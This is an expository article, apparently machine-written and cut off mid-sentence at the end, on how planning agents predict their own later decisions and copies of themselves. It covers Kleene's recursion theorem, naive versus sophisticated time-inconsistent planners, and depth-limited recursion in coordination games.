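# Planning with a copy of yourself in the model: how an agent can simulate its own future decisions, and when the recursion stops

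## Why a planner has to predict itself

A planner is a program that predicts the consequences of each action available to it and takes the action with the best predicted consequences. Its world model is the part that makes the predictions, and its horizon is the number of future steps it considers. The planner's actions over those steps depend on what it observes along the way, so a full description of its behaviour needs a policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history the planner may have seen.

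In most textbook examples, the planner is separate from what it predicts. A chess program's world model covers the board and the opponent's replies, and nothing on the board depends on how the program works out its moves. A planner that acts in a wider world is part of what it has to predict, because it will make further choices later, and those choices affect what its present action is worth. Other programs may also try to predict it, and some of them may be copies of it. An accurate prediction then includes the planner's own decision, so the planner must work out what it will decide while it is still deciding. This problem is a subject of both decision theory and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason.

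### A planner that leaves itself out

The standard way to look ahead is to search a tree of possible action sequences. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the rule for an optimal policy: take the maximum over the next action, average over what the agent may observe after it, take the maximum over the action after that, and so on to the horizon. Each maximum after the first stands for a later choice, and the formula assumes that the agent will be free to make that choice and will make it well.

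The post *World-models containing self-models* describes a case in which this goes wrong. A system learns a task over many episodes. Its world model takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward, and a tree search over the model picks the actions. One action gives a large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode. The post gives no figures, so suppose that an episode has 10 steps, an ordinary action gives a reward of 1, and the special action gives 5 but is available only at the first step. Ten ordinary actions give a total of 10. The search values the special action at 14, because it adds 9 for ordinary actions in the remaining steps, and so picks it. The system then does nothing for nine steps and receives a total of 5.

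More experience does not fix this. Each special action adds nine records of a null action with zero reward, and the world model correctly learns that null actions give no reward. It never learns that the special action leads to null actions, because actions are inputs to the model and the search supplies them. The search keeps supplying ordinary actions for steps 2 to 10. The model has no records of ordinary actions in that state, so it will presumably predict the usual reward of 1 for each, and the predicted total may still be 14 after a thousand episodes.

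The post's remedy is a second model that maps each state to the next one with no action as input, so it also has to learn how actions are selected. To judge a first action, the system applies the original model once and the second model for the remaining nine steps. The estimate is now 5 for the special action and 10 for the ordinary one.

AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter proposed as a standard for general intelligence, has the same gap. According to Wyeth and Hutter, AIXI assumes that no event in the environment can overwrite its policy, much as a person playing a video game assumes that the game cannot change the player. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls this type of agent "ignorant" in a setting where agents can rewrite themselves. An ignorant agent predicts the future as though its later self could not change, while a "realistic"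 one takes the change into account. The paper adds that an agent could have a world model that covers self-modification and still rank its actions by the ignorant rule. A planner therefore also has to use its knowledge of the world when it predicts its own later actions.

### Later selves and same-choice copies

An inner copy is an instance of the planner's own decision procedure inside a future the planner is predicting. Inner copies come in two kinds.

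A later self acts after the planner and has fewer steps left to plan. In the episode above, the planner at step 1 has ten steps ahead of it, and its later self at step 2 has nine. A same-choice copy faces the same decision as the planner, with just as many steps left to plan. It may be a second machine running the same program, or a simulation that another agent runs to predict what the planner will do.

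The two-roads game is the simplest problem in which a planner faces a copy that makes the same choice. Two copies of one planner each choose left or right without communicating. Each scores 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose alike. The copies have the same code and information, so if the code is deterministic, they will choose alike and score 0.

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a better-known related game, in which two copies of an agent each cooperate or defect. Each copy scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Acting alike can therefore help the players, whereas it hurts them in the two-roads game. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways of handling the dilemma. Classical game theory treats each player's choice as separate from the world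 the player predicts, and recommends defection. An agent that includes itself in its predictions can anticipate that its copy will decide as it does, which makes cooperation the better choice.

Exact copies are an extreme case of similarity between agents. Meulemans and colleagues point out that agents can also resemble each other because they come from a common source, as several AI systems built on one base model do, or because they separately arrived at similar solutions to a similar task. The problem also arises between agents that don't resemble each other. To accurately predict others who are predicting it, an agent has to predict what they will conclude about its own behaviour. This makes the calculation circular, because each agent's predictions depend on the others'.

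### How a program can refer to its own code

The direct way to find out what an inner copy will do is to run it, so the planner needs its own decision procedure inside its world model. This looks impossible at first, because a program that contains a complete description of itself would seem to need a description of that description, and so on without end.

*Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) shows that the obvious way to make a machine predict itself, giving it a description of itself, fails. If a universal machine, one that can run any program it receives, is given its own description together with some input w, it will compute what it would do if it had received w alone. But its actual input also includes the description. To make it compute what it does with that full input, one would have to nest descriptions inside descriptions forever,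 which would make the input infinitely long.

A program can avoid this by rebuilding its own text instead of storing it. The following two lines of Python print themselves exactly:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string s is a template for the whole program, with a gap, marked %r, where the string itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of s. (The \n stands for a line break, and %% becomes %.) The program contains one template and one instruction that uses it twice, with no nesting.

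Stephen Kleene proved the general result in 1938, and it now goes by the name of his second recursion theorem. Number all programs, and write {e}(x) for the output of program number e on input x. The theorem states that for every computable function f of two inputs there is a program z such that

{z}(x) = f(z, x) for every x.

Here f can be any task that uses a program's code as an ingredient. For each such task, some program carries it out using its own code. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) proves this in one line, using a routine S that builds a value into a program. S(p, y) is the number of a program that behaves on x as program p behaves on the pair (y, x). Let e be a program that computes f(S(t, t), x) on the pair (t, x), and let z = S(e, e). Then, writing {z}(x) for the output of program z on x, we have {z}(x) = {e}(e, x) = f(S(e, e), x) = f(z, x). The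 program e is again the template, and S fills its gap with a copy of e.

A planner's world model may include the planner's own code and describe a universe in which that planner is running. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the same device to write an agent and a universe whose programs refer to each other.

### The naive planner, and where it loops

With access to its own code secured, the most direct planner is easy to write down. Leave chance out of the world for simplicity:

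```
plan(situation):
    for each action a open in situation:
        run the world model forward from (situation, a)
        whenever the run reaches an inner copy
        that has a choice to make, in situation s:
            let that copy take the action plan(s)
        value[a] = total reward over the finished run
    return the action with the highest value
```

This works on the forced-inaction problem, provided that the world model covers the mechanism that disables the planner. After the special action, the run reaches no inner copy with a choice to make, so nine steps pass without reward and the value is 5. After an ordinary action, the run reaches the later self at step 2, and the planner calls itself with nine steps left. Each call has one fewer step to plan than the one before, so the calls end at the last step, where no later self remains. The calls then return, and the ordinary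 action gets its correct value of 10.

On the two-roads game, the same program never returns. It starts by scoring left, which depends on what the other copy does. The other copy is in the same situation, so the program predicts its choice by calling `plan` on the two-roads game. That call also starts with left and makes the same call again, so no call ever finishes scoring left or moves on to right. On a real machine, the unfinished calls pile up until memory is full.

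A faster computer would not help, because the call can never finish. Suppose it finished after T steps. The inner call runs the same deterministic program on the same input, so it would also take T steps, and the outer call needs at least one more step after the inner call returns. T would then have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible for a finite number. Storing the answer for reuse would not help either, because no call ever finishes to produce one.

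Wolpert proves that a computer can simulate itself and halt. He considers a universe consisting of a computer and its surroundings, and assumes that its laws are computable and that the computer can run any program. Using Kleene's theorem, he shows that for every span of time Δt there is a program which, loaded at the start, eventually halts and outputs the complete state of the universe at time Δt, including the state of the computer itself. He gives the example of a laptop with expandable memory. The user feeds in the present state of everything around it, cuts it off from the rest of the world and lets it run.

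Wolpert also proves that the simulation must end later than the moment it predicts. If it finished by Δt, the computer's memory at Δt would have to equal an encoding of both the surroundings and that same memory, but this encoding is longer than the memory. The delay stops the regress because the program only has to reproduce the first Δt steps of its own run, which is still incomplete at that point. The naive planner, by contrast, needs its copy's finished decision before making its own. If it gets that decision by running the copy, the copy's computation must be shorter than its own.

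### The model and the modeller

Planning is one case of a wider difficulty, that of modeling a world that contains you. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so to model it in every detail she would have to model herself in every detail. Demski and Garrabrant say she can't do this because "An agent can't fit inside its own head."

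Kleene's theorem removes part of this obstacle, since a short program can reproduce its own code, but it does not make that code run faster. A commenter on *World-models containing self-models* points out that an agent that tries every hypothesis up to l bits long, and runs each for up to t steps, needs about 2^l × t steps in all. A hypothesis that describes the agent has only t steps to predict that whole computation. For l = 20, the computation is about a million times longer than the hypothesis is allowed to run. The post's author, who had thought self-modelling fairly easy for computable agents, agreed that this was a real problem and thought the underlying question was how to reason about large computations with small ones.

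Besides the problem of size, a prediction can change the outcome it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of a road still under construction, while the builders look at the map and deliberately build a different route. No map will be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows about roads. In the two-roads game, each player makes a prediction and then acts on it, so if each predicts that the other will go left, both go right and both predictions are wrong.

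## Later selves: recursion that ends with the planning horizon

The program `plan` halts on the forced-inaction problem, where each call has fewer steps left to plan. It runs forever on the two-roads game, where the number of steps left never falls. These cases suggest a general condition for halting.

### A number that falls with every call

Give every call of the planner a whole number, zero or larger. The planner is certain to halt if

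- every inner call carries a smaller number than the call that makes it,
- each call makes finitely many inner calls,
- a call that carries zero makes none, and
- the world model's own steps, between one inner call and the next, come to an end.

The proof is by induction. A call at zero makes no inner calls and only runs the world model's steps, which end. For n above zero, suppose that every call with a number below n halts. A call at n makes finitely many inner calls, each with a smaller number, so they all halt. The work between them also ends, so the call at n halts. By induction, every call halts. The same argument shows that a planner that starts at n has a depth of at most n, where depth is the number of simulations nested one inside another.

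The third condition follows from the first, since no whole number lies below zero, but a programmer still has to write it out as the base case, the rule an inner copy follows when it may simulate no further. The other conditions are all needed. If the numbers could be fractions, they could fall forever, as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on do. A planner with infinitely many actions to score would never finish. And if the world contains an unrelated program that loops forever, a planner that tries to simulate it to the end will hang, even if it handles its own copies correctly.

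A planner that looks ahead to a fixed last step already has a suitable number, the count of its later selves still to come. In the ten-step episode this is 9 at the first step and 0 at the last. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, ends a recursion over possible futures in this way, by setting the value of every history longer than some large T to zero. Sometimes the state of the world serves as the counter. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues, includes a tic-tac-toe player that uses one function to simulate both its own later moves and its opponent's. The function has no separate counter, but every move fills one of nine squares, so the recursion stops when the board is full.

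However, the planning horizon must end at a fixed step. If a planner always looks ten steps ahead, its later self at step 2 will plan up to step 11, and its later self at step 3 up to step 12. To predict step 2 exactly, the planner would have to simulate a copy that also has ten steps to plan, and that copy would have to do the same, so the recursion would never end. The planner can stop it by treating its later self as if it had only nine steps left, but its predictions will sometimes be wrong. The horizon also doesn't stop the recursion when the planner simulates a same-choice copy, because that copy has as many steps left as the planner.

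### Choosing, valuing and storing

For later selves, the recursion fits into two functions that call each other:

```
choose(s, n):
    return the action a with the highest value(s, a, n)

value(s, a, n):
    total = U(s, a)
    if n = 0: return total
    for each possible next state s', with probability p:
        a' = choose(s', n - 1)
        total = total + p × value(s', a', n - 1)
    return total
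```

Here s is the current state, U(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and n is the number of later selves still to come. To choose, the planner needs the value of each action, and to value an action it needs to know what its later self will choose. The number n stays the same when `choose` calls `value` and drops by one before `value` calls `choose`. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, define their agents by this mutual recursion. Their version of `choose` is noisy. It picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(α × value), so the choice is uniformly random at α = 0 and approaches a strict maximum as α grows.

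Without stored results, the recursion explores the whole tree of possible futures. With 4 actions and 3 possible outcomes for each, every step has 12 branches, so six steps give 12^6, or about 3 million paths. Many of these paths lead to the same state with the same number of steps left, and `choose` repeats the same calculation each time. If the program stores each result the first time, a world of 100 states needs at most 100 × 6 entries with 12 branches each, or 7,200 evaluations. Doubling the horizon to twelve steps doubles this maximum to 14,400, while the number of paths rises to about 9 trillion.

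Backward induction fills in the same table from the other end. At the last step, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. The planner stores these actions and their values, uses them to find the best action at the step before, and works back to the present.

Storing computed values saves work only when different futures lead to the same state. Hibbard's agent assigns values to whole histories, and histories that differ at any point never become the same, so a table would need an entry for every node of the tree. Hibbard says the recursion takes a lot of computation and concludes that an agent with limited resources must approximate it.

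If a planner's preferences stay the same, predicting what its later self will do is the same as picking the best action for it. The second call in `value` is then redundant, because `choose` has already computed the value of the chosen action. The simulation affects the decision only when the later self would rank the actions differently from the present one.

### When the later self has other preferences

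Most planners discount, giving a reward less weight the later it comes. Exponential discounting multiplies the weight by a fixed factor for every step of delay. The ratio between the values of two future rewards then stays the same as they draw nearer, so the planner's preference between them never changes. Any other discount curve can make the preference reverse. In slides on their work, Evans and colleagues use the weight 1/(1 + delay) and a choice between $70 on day 7 and $80 on day 8. On day 0 the two are worth 8.75 and 8.89, so the agent prefers to wait for the $80. On day 7 they are worth 70 and 40, so it takes the $70.

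This curve is called hyperbolic. In *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, Ainslie (2009) says that it describes how people and other animals value delayed rewards, and reports that it has held up in repeated tests.

A planner with such preferences can predict its later selves in two ways. Evans and colleagues give each call a delay d, which records how far in the future the action lies:

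```
value(s, a, n, d):
    total = U(s, a) / (1 + d)
    if n = 0: return total
    for each possible next state s', with probability p:
        naive:           a' = choose(s', n - 1, d + 1)
        sophisticated:   a' = choose(s', n - 1, 0)
        total = total + p × value(s', a', n - 1, d + 1)
    return total
```

"Naive" is used here as the opposite of "sophisticated", a contrast that the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin highlighted. A naive planner carries the delay over into the simulated self, which then weighs its options from the planner's present position in time. A sophisticated planner resets the delay to 0, because the later self's next reward will be immediate when it acts. Both planners use d + 1 in the last line of the loop, since they judge the outcome from the present. When either planner really acts, its delay is 0, so only the sophisticated planner predicts its own behaviour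 correctly.

The reset is one reason to keep n and d separate. A program that stopped at delay 10 and had no other counter would never finish in the sophisticated case, because every inner copy would restart the delay at 0.

Suppose a traveller must choose between two roads. The direct road leads to a reward of 18 at delay 4 but passes a temptation worth 10 at delay 2, and anyone who takes the temptation goes no further. The detour leads to a reward of 17, also at delay 4, and passes no temptation.

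| Judged from | Temptation (10) | End of direct road (18) | End of detour (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 10/3 = 3.33 | 18/5 = 3.6 | 17/5 = 3.4 |
| One step down the direct road | 10/2 = 5 | 18/4 = 4.5 | |
| The temptation itself | 10/1 = 10 | 18/3 = 6 | |

The naive planner simulates a later self that compares 3.33 with 3.6 and walks past the temptation. It therefore values the direct road at 3.6 and chooses it over the detour. One step later it already prefers the temptation, and when it gets there it stops and collects 10. The sophisticated planner simulates a later self that compares 10 with 6 and stops at the temptation. It therefore values the direct road at only 3.33, so it takes the detour, which it values at 3.4, and collects 17.

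Small changes in the rewards alter the result. If the detour led to 16, it would be worth 3.2 at the start, and the sophisticated planner would take the direct road knowing it would stop halfway. If the direct road led to more than 30, the later self would keep going, and the planner could safely take that road. Accurate prediction lets the planner act before its preferences shift, as long as some action at the start is worth taking, but it does not prevent the shift.

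### Working backwards from choices to preferences

Evans and colleagues built these planners to infer people's preferences from their choices. A program that assumes people choose optimally except for random errors will infer that someone who smokes every day while trying to quit simply likes smoking. Their program instead compares many possible agents, which differ in their rewards, beliefs, noise and discounting, and in whether they are naive, sophisticated or unbiased. It uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them probably made the observed choices.

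The test cases are walks on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice, a naive planner, heads for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and ends up eating there. Beth, a sophisticated planner with similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw one of these walks after two earlier ones that suggested a preference for the café. They rated several explanations from 1 to 3, and the highest-rated were that Alice yielded to temptation and that Beth avoided it. The second experiment left out the earlier walks and asked 71 people to explain the walk in their own words. False beliefs (for example, the walker did not know that a nearer shop was open) and plain preferences now ranked above temptation, both in people's answers and in the program's results. Evans and colleagues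 explain that temptation fits these walks only for a narrow range of rewards, so it is a less likely explanation when nothing else is known.

The third experiment tested whether people infer an agent's preference by counting its choices. Fifty people saw one agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. 54% concluded that the agent preferred the café, and the program gave that conclusion a probability of 59%. A version of the program without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the visit to the café as noise. The margin of error of 7 points means that people may have been evenly split, but the result still shows that many people don't simply count choices. All three experiments compare the program with human judges, and none checks whether the judges were right about a real person's preferences. Evans and colleagues want later work to overcome this limitation.

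### What accurate self-prediction gains and loses

How much a planner gains by predicting itself correctly depends on the task. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, study this on a graph whose edges have costs. An agent must travel from a start node to a goal. At every node, it multiplies the cost of its next edge by a factor b greater than 1 and leaves all later costs unchanged. The recursion ends because the graph has no cycles, so the length of the longest path to the goal falls with every step.

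Write c(u, v) for the cost of the edge from u to v, and C(u) for the total cost a sophisticated agent will actually incur from u to the goal. At u, the agent picks the next node v that minimises b·c(u, v) + C(v). It can find its whole path by working back from the goal and computing one number, C(u), for each node. In *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017), the same researchers add sunk-cost bias, a reluctance to write off costs already incurred. The agent then has to predict its later selves' choices at every node for every total cost it might have incurred by then. Their algorithm still runs in time polynomial in the number of nodes and the sum of all edge costs.

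A sophisticated agent never pays more than b times the lowest possible cost. Let O(u) be that lowest cost from u, let v be the node the agent picks, and let w be the next node on the cheapest path. Then

C(u) ≤ b·c(u, v) + C(v) ≤ b·c(u, w) + C(w) ≤ b·c(u, w) + b·O(w) = b·O(u).

The first step holds because b is greater than 1, and the second because the agent preferred v to w. The third follows by induction, assuming the result for w, which is closer to the goal. The base case is the nodes one edge from the goal, where the agent cannot choose wrongly.

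For naive agents no such limit exists, and the loss can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss someone who must write a report and finds it more costly each day. Suppose their example is extended to eleven days, with b = 2 and a cost that starts at 1 and grows by half each day, reaching 57.7 on the last. Each day, the naive writer counts today's cost double, compares it with tomorrow's cost, which is only 1.5 times today's, and waits until the deadline. The sophisticated writer reasons back from the end. On the tenth day, the writer would wait for the eleventh. Waiting on the ninth day would therefore mean a two-day delay, which multiplies the cost by 2.25. This is more than double, so the ninth-day self would do the work at once. The pattern repeats every two days back to the start, so the sophisticated writer finishes on the first day at a cost of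 1.

If the same numbers are rewards and the agent may take only one, the naive agent plans to wait for the 57.7 but gives in on the tenth day and takes 38.4. The sophisticated agent foresees that its tenth-day self would give in. Its ninth-day self would therefore be waiting for 38.4, which is less than twice the 25.6 on offer that day, so it too would give in. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the agent takes 1 on the first day. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when the aim is to collect rewards, a naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the best total, while a sophisticated one may get an exponentially small share.

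Underestimating its own bias can also hurt an agent more than overestimating it. An agent that overestimates its bias, believing the factor is b′ instead of b, incurs at most b′ times the lowest cost, while one that underestimates it can do as badly as a naive agent.

A larger reward can even make a sophisticated agent refuse a task. Let b = 2, and suppose the agent gives up wherever the cost it perceives exceeds the reward at the goal. From the start, an edge of cost 3 leads to a node v. From v, the agent can go straight to the goal at a cost of 3, or move to a node w at no cost and reach the goal from there at a cost of 5. With a reward of 9, it would give up at w, where the 5 feels like 10. It would therefore go straight to the goal from v, so from the start the whole trip looks like 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, which is just acceptable. With a reward of 10, it would no longer give up at w, so at v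 it would put off the effort by going through w. From the start, the trip now looks like 6 + 5 = 11, so the agent refuses the task until the reward reaches 11.

Extra options for the later self can hurt the present one, so removing them in advance sometimes helps. In a simple case Ainslie describes, pigeons got a small reward soon if they pecked a red key, and a larger one later if they left it alone. Some birds learned to first peck a green key whose only effect was to keep the red key from appearing.

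Recent work has concentrated on naive agents that replan at every step. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) considers an agent that must reach a target amount of progress by a deadline to earn a reward. The agent weights a future cost or reward, t steps away, by β·δ^t, where β captures the bias towards the present and δ ordinary long-run discounting. Suppose the agent has two days to complete 12 units, the reward is 100 after the second day, β = 0.5, δ = 1, and a day's work costs the square of the units done. On day one, the cheapest schedule is 4 units now and 8 tomorrow. Its discounted cost is 16 + 64/2 = 48, below the discounted reward of 50, so the agent does 4 units. On day two, the remaining 8 units cost 64 and the reward is still discounted to 50, so the agent quits and earns nothing. A planner that foresaw this could do 5 units on the first day and leave 7 for the second.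 The discounted cost on day one would be 25 + 49/2 = 49.5, and the cost on day two would be 49, both below 50.

Akagi and Kurashima prove that an agent can quit midway only if β is below a threshold, and they calculate that this threshold rises as δ falls. An agent that only discounts exponentially (β = 1) never quits midway. They also warn that a designer could exploit naive agents by setting goals that the agents will work towards but never reach.

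Predicting such an agent is much easier than steering it. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) look for the fewest edges to add to or delete from a task graph so that a naive agent completes certain tasks on its way. They show that this problem is NP-hard even on graphs that are almost trees, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

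### Planning without a last step

If the future has no last step, no call carries zero and backward induction has nowhere to begin. With exponential discounting, this hardly matters. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Everything after the first 50 steps is then worth at most

0.9^50 + 0.9^51 + … = 0.9^50 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.05,

out of a possible total of 10. A planner that ignores those later steps finds a plan within about 0.05 of the best one. The required horizon grows as the planner becomes more patient, and a factor of 0.99 takes 757 steps to reach the same accuracy.

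Value iteration, a standard algorithm, solves the problem for a horizon of one step, then two, then three, reusing the stored values each time. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) note in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that the values converge to those of the infinite-horizon problem, and that the policy becomes optimal after finitely many rounds. The infinite-horizon problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the state, so the agent doesn't need to track how many steps remain.

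Time-inconsistent planners lack this guarantee. A sophisticated planner can at best follow a consistent plan, in which each self's action is best for that self, given that all later selves follow the plan. *Variance strikes back* (2025) describes such a plan as an equilibrium in a game that an agent plays against its future selves. If there is a last step and no self has two equally good best actions, backward induction finds exactly one such plan.

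Suppose a chore costs 10 on the day the agent does it, and each day of delay adds a fee of 4, payable at a later date. The agent counts immediate costs double, so doing the chore today feels like 20. If a later self will do it in one, two or three days, waiting feels like 14, 18 or 22. Each self therefore waits if the chore will get done within two days, and otherwise does it that day.

If the chore has a deadline, the last self has to do it, the two before it would wait, the one before those would do it, and so on back in steps of three. The agent therefore does the chore on day 1 if the deadline is day 10, on day 2 if it is day 11, on day 3 if it is day 12, and on day 1 again if it is day 13. The answer keeps cycling and never settles, however distant the deadline is. Without a deadline, all three patterns are consistent plans, and the agent's preferences don't determine which one it follows.

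If delay has no penalty, no consistent plan of this kind exists. Each self would rather wait if any later self will do the chore (10 against 20), but would do it at once if none will, assuming that never doing it is worse still. Suppose the plan has some self do the chore. No later self can be due to do it, or this one would wait. But if the chore were still undone, the next self would have nobody left to rely on and would do it, which is a contradiction. A plan in which nobody does the chore also fails, because each self would then do it at once. With a deadline, the agent waits until the final day, however distant that is.

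### Self-prediction that feeds back into the choice

An agent using backward induction works out what its later selves will do before it chooses what to do now. Ainslie argues that people also reason in the other direction, treating what they do now as evidence of what they will do later. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction, in which a person's forecast of their own behaviour feeds back into the choice they are still making.

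The theory explains willpower as a bargain between successive selves, similar to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One piece of chocolate does a dieter no measurable harm, but by eating it she loses the expectation that she will keep to her diet. Each choice then stands for a whole series, and hyperbolic discounting makes people more patient about a series than about a single choice. Suppose that every five steps an agent can have 10 at once or 25 two steps later, with the same weights as before. If the agent considers only the first choice, it prefers the 10, because the 25 is worth only 25/3, or 8.33. But three such choices together are worth 12.58 if the agent always takes the 10 and 13.38 if it always waits.

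Ainslie cites an experiment by Kirby and Guastello in which students chose between a smaller amount of money or pizza now and a larger one a week later. Those who decided week by week for five weeks took the smaller amount more often than those who had to decide for all five weeks at the start. Rats choosing between amounts of sugar water did the same. These results support the theory's claim that choosing for a whole series at once increases patience. There is less evidence for its claim that a present choice can bind a series together merely by serving as a forecast. Students who were told that each choice predicted their later ones became moderately more patient, but Ainslie grants that the claim is hard to test directly and relies mainly on thought experiments.

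The feedback also creates a loop that the planning horizon does not end. A dieter who expects to resist sees the benefits of the diet as within reach, so she has more to lose by giving in and is more likely to resist. If she then finds a plausible excuse, she becomes less confident and loses some of her motivation. Her forecast and her current choice depend on each other. Both concern the same moment, so going round the loop does not reduce the number of steps left to plan. Two people with identical tastes and options may act differently because one expected to resist and the other expected to lapse. Ainslie concludes that even the person herself cannot predict her choice from her incentives alone.

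## Copies facing the same choice: stopping at a chosen depth

When the inner copy faces the same decision as the planner, the planning horizon can't end the recursion because it doesn't shrink from one copy to the next. The designer has to add a depth limit that decreases with each copy.

### A counter and a base case

The usual choice is a limit on depth. Here d is the number of further simulations that may be nested inside the current call:

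```
plan(s, d):
    if d = 0: return default(s)
    for each action a open in s:
        run the world model forward from (s, a),
        letting any copy that faces the choice s take plan(s, d - 1)
        value[a] = total reward over the run
    return the action with the highest value
```

The base case is the rule `default`, which might be to always go left or to pick at random. Each inner copy lowers d by one, so the program meets the general condition for halting.

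A planner with both later selves and same-choice copies needs two counters, n for the remaining later selves and d for the remaining depth. Each later self will act with the full depth limit D, so an accurate simulation of it has to reset d to D. The recursion still ends, because n × (D + 1) + d falls with every call. It drops by 1 when the planner simulates a same-choice copy, and by d + 1 when it simulates a later self.

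### The two-roads game at every depth

Suppose the base case in the two-roads game is to go left. A planner of depth 1 predicts that its copy will go left, so it goes right. A planner of depth 2 simulates the depth-1 planner, predicts that its copy will go right, and goes left.

| Depth | Predicted road of the copy | Road taken | Expected score | Score against a real copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no prediction | left | none | 0 |
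| 1 | left | right | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | right | left | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | left | right | 1 | 0 |

The pattern continues, with copies at even depths going left and copies at odd depths going right. The two real copies have the same depth, so they always take the same road. From depth 1 on, each expects 1 and receives 0.

More depth can't fix this. For any n, a planner of depth n models its copy as having depth n − 1, but the copy actually has depth n.

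A random base case works in this game only because an even split happens to be a consistent answer to it. If depth 0 picks each road with probability 1/2, a planner of depth 1 expects 0.5 from either road. If it breaks the tie by flipping its own coin, every deeper planner will do the same, and two copies will score 0.5 on average, as they expected. With a bonus of 0.1 for going left, depth 1 prefers left (0.6 against 0.5), depth 2 goes right, depth 3 goes left, and the copies clash again.

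### Games in which the answer settles

Now suppose the copies score 1 if they choose alike and 0 if they choose differently. With a base case of left, a depth-1 planner predicts left and goes left, and so does every deeper planner. The predictions are correct and both copies score 1. With a base case of right, every planner goes right instead.

The base case can also lead to a poor outcome at every depth. Suppose the copies score 5 if they meet on the right, 1 if they meet on the left, and 0 if they don't meet. A planner that predicts left will go left, since that scores 1 and going right scores 0. So if the base case is left, planners at every depth go left. A random base case would do better, because a planner at depth 1 would then expect 2.5 from going right and 0.5 from going left.

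In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the base case affects only the prediction of a depth-1 planner. Defecting has a higher payoff against any fixed prediction, so every planner of depth 1 or more defects. Planners of depth 2 or more predict their copies correctly, but both copies end up worse off than if they had both cooperated.

In all these games the planner's action depends only on the action it predicts. With finitely many actions and a fixed rule for ties, the sequence of actions chosen at depths 0, 1, 2 and so on must eventually repeat. If the sequence settles on one action, planners beyond the depth where it settles predict their copies correctly. If it cycles through several actions, planners at neighbouring depths always choose differently, so every planner in the cycle is wrong about its copy.

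### Why the counter has to be built in

No general test can determine in advance whether a group of programs that simulate each other will halt, so a designer cannot rely on one to replace the counter. This follows from Rice's theorem, which covers properties of what programs do, such as halting on a given input, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no test can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

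To prove this, suppose such a test exists, and let X be a program with the property and Y a program without it. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that obtains its own code, applies the test to itself, and then behaves like Y if the answer is yes and like X if the answer is no. The test is wrong about this program either way. Wolpert uses Rice's theorem to show that many questions about simulation and self-simulation are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them in every case.

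Limiting the check to programs that simulate each other does not make it possible. Take any program P and let two players both run the following code, starting with `play(0)`:

```
play(k):
    run P for k steps
    if P has finished: go left
    otherwise: simulate the other player's play(k + 1)
               and take the opposite road
```

The simulations stop at k = 50 if P finishes after 50 steps, and they never stop if P never finishes. We could therefore use a test for whether these players halt to determine whether any given P halts.

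It can still be easy to tell whether a particular program halts. For example, we can prove that the naive planner never halts on the two-roads game. A checker could also accept only programs in which it finds a number that falls with each recursive call. It would accept a planner with a depth counter, but it would reject some other programs that do halt.

A time limit also guarantees that the planning ends, but a longer limit only delays the choice without changing it. Suppose the planner runs its inner copy for at most T steps and assumes the copy goes left if it hasn't answered by then. As with the naive planner, the inner copy can't finish before the planner that runs it, so the simulation always times out and the planner goes right, just as it would at depth 1.

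The depth counter must also be passed to every simulated copy of the planner. If the other player is a differently written program that predicts the planner by running `plan(s, D)`, and the planner simulates this program as an ordinary part of the world, each round starts again at the full depth D and the recursion never ends. By Rice's theorem, the planner has no general way to recognise every program that behaves as it does. It can avoid this endless recursion by counting each simulation of any other agent, or by also limiting the world model's steps.

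### Three methods that count levels

In multi-agent planning, agents that model each other face the same regress even when they are not copies. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995), in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, give each agent a payoff matrix, which lists what it receives for every combination of actions. In their Recursive Modeling Method, an agent predicts another agent using one or more models, each with a probability. An intentional model represents the other agent as rational, with a payoff matrix and models of its own, so the recursion continues. A sub-intentional model predicts behaviour from design or physics. A no-information model gives every action the same probability. The recursion ends at models of the last two kinds, and the agent works back up from them to its own choice.

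Their example has two robots that can observe from point P1, observe from point P2, or stay put. Both benefit from all the information gathered, worth 2 from P1 and 4 from P2, but each pays for its own travel. For robot 1, the trip costs 1 to P1 and 2 to P2. Trees probably hide P2 from robot 2, and robot 1 gives a probability of 0.1 that robot 2 can see it. Robot 1 has no idea how robot 2 models it, so the recursion ends there with equal probabilities. Under that assumption, robot 2 goes to P2 if it can see it and otherwise stays put. Robot 1 then expects

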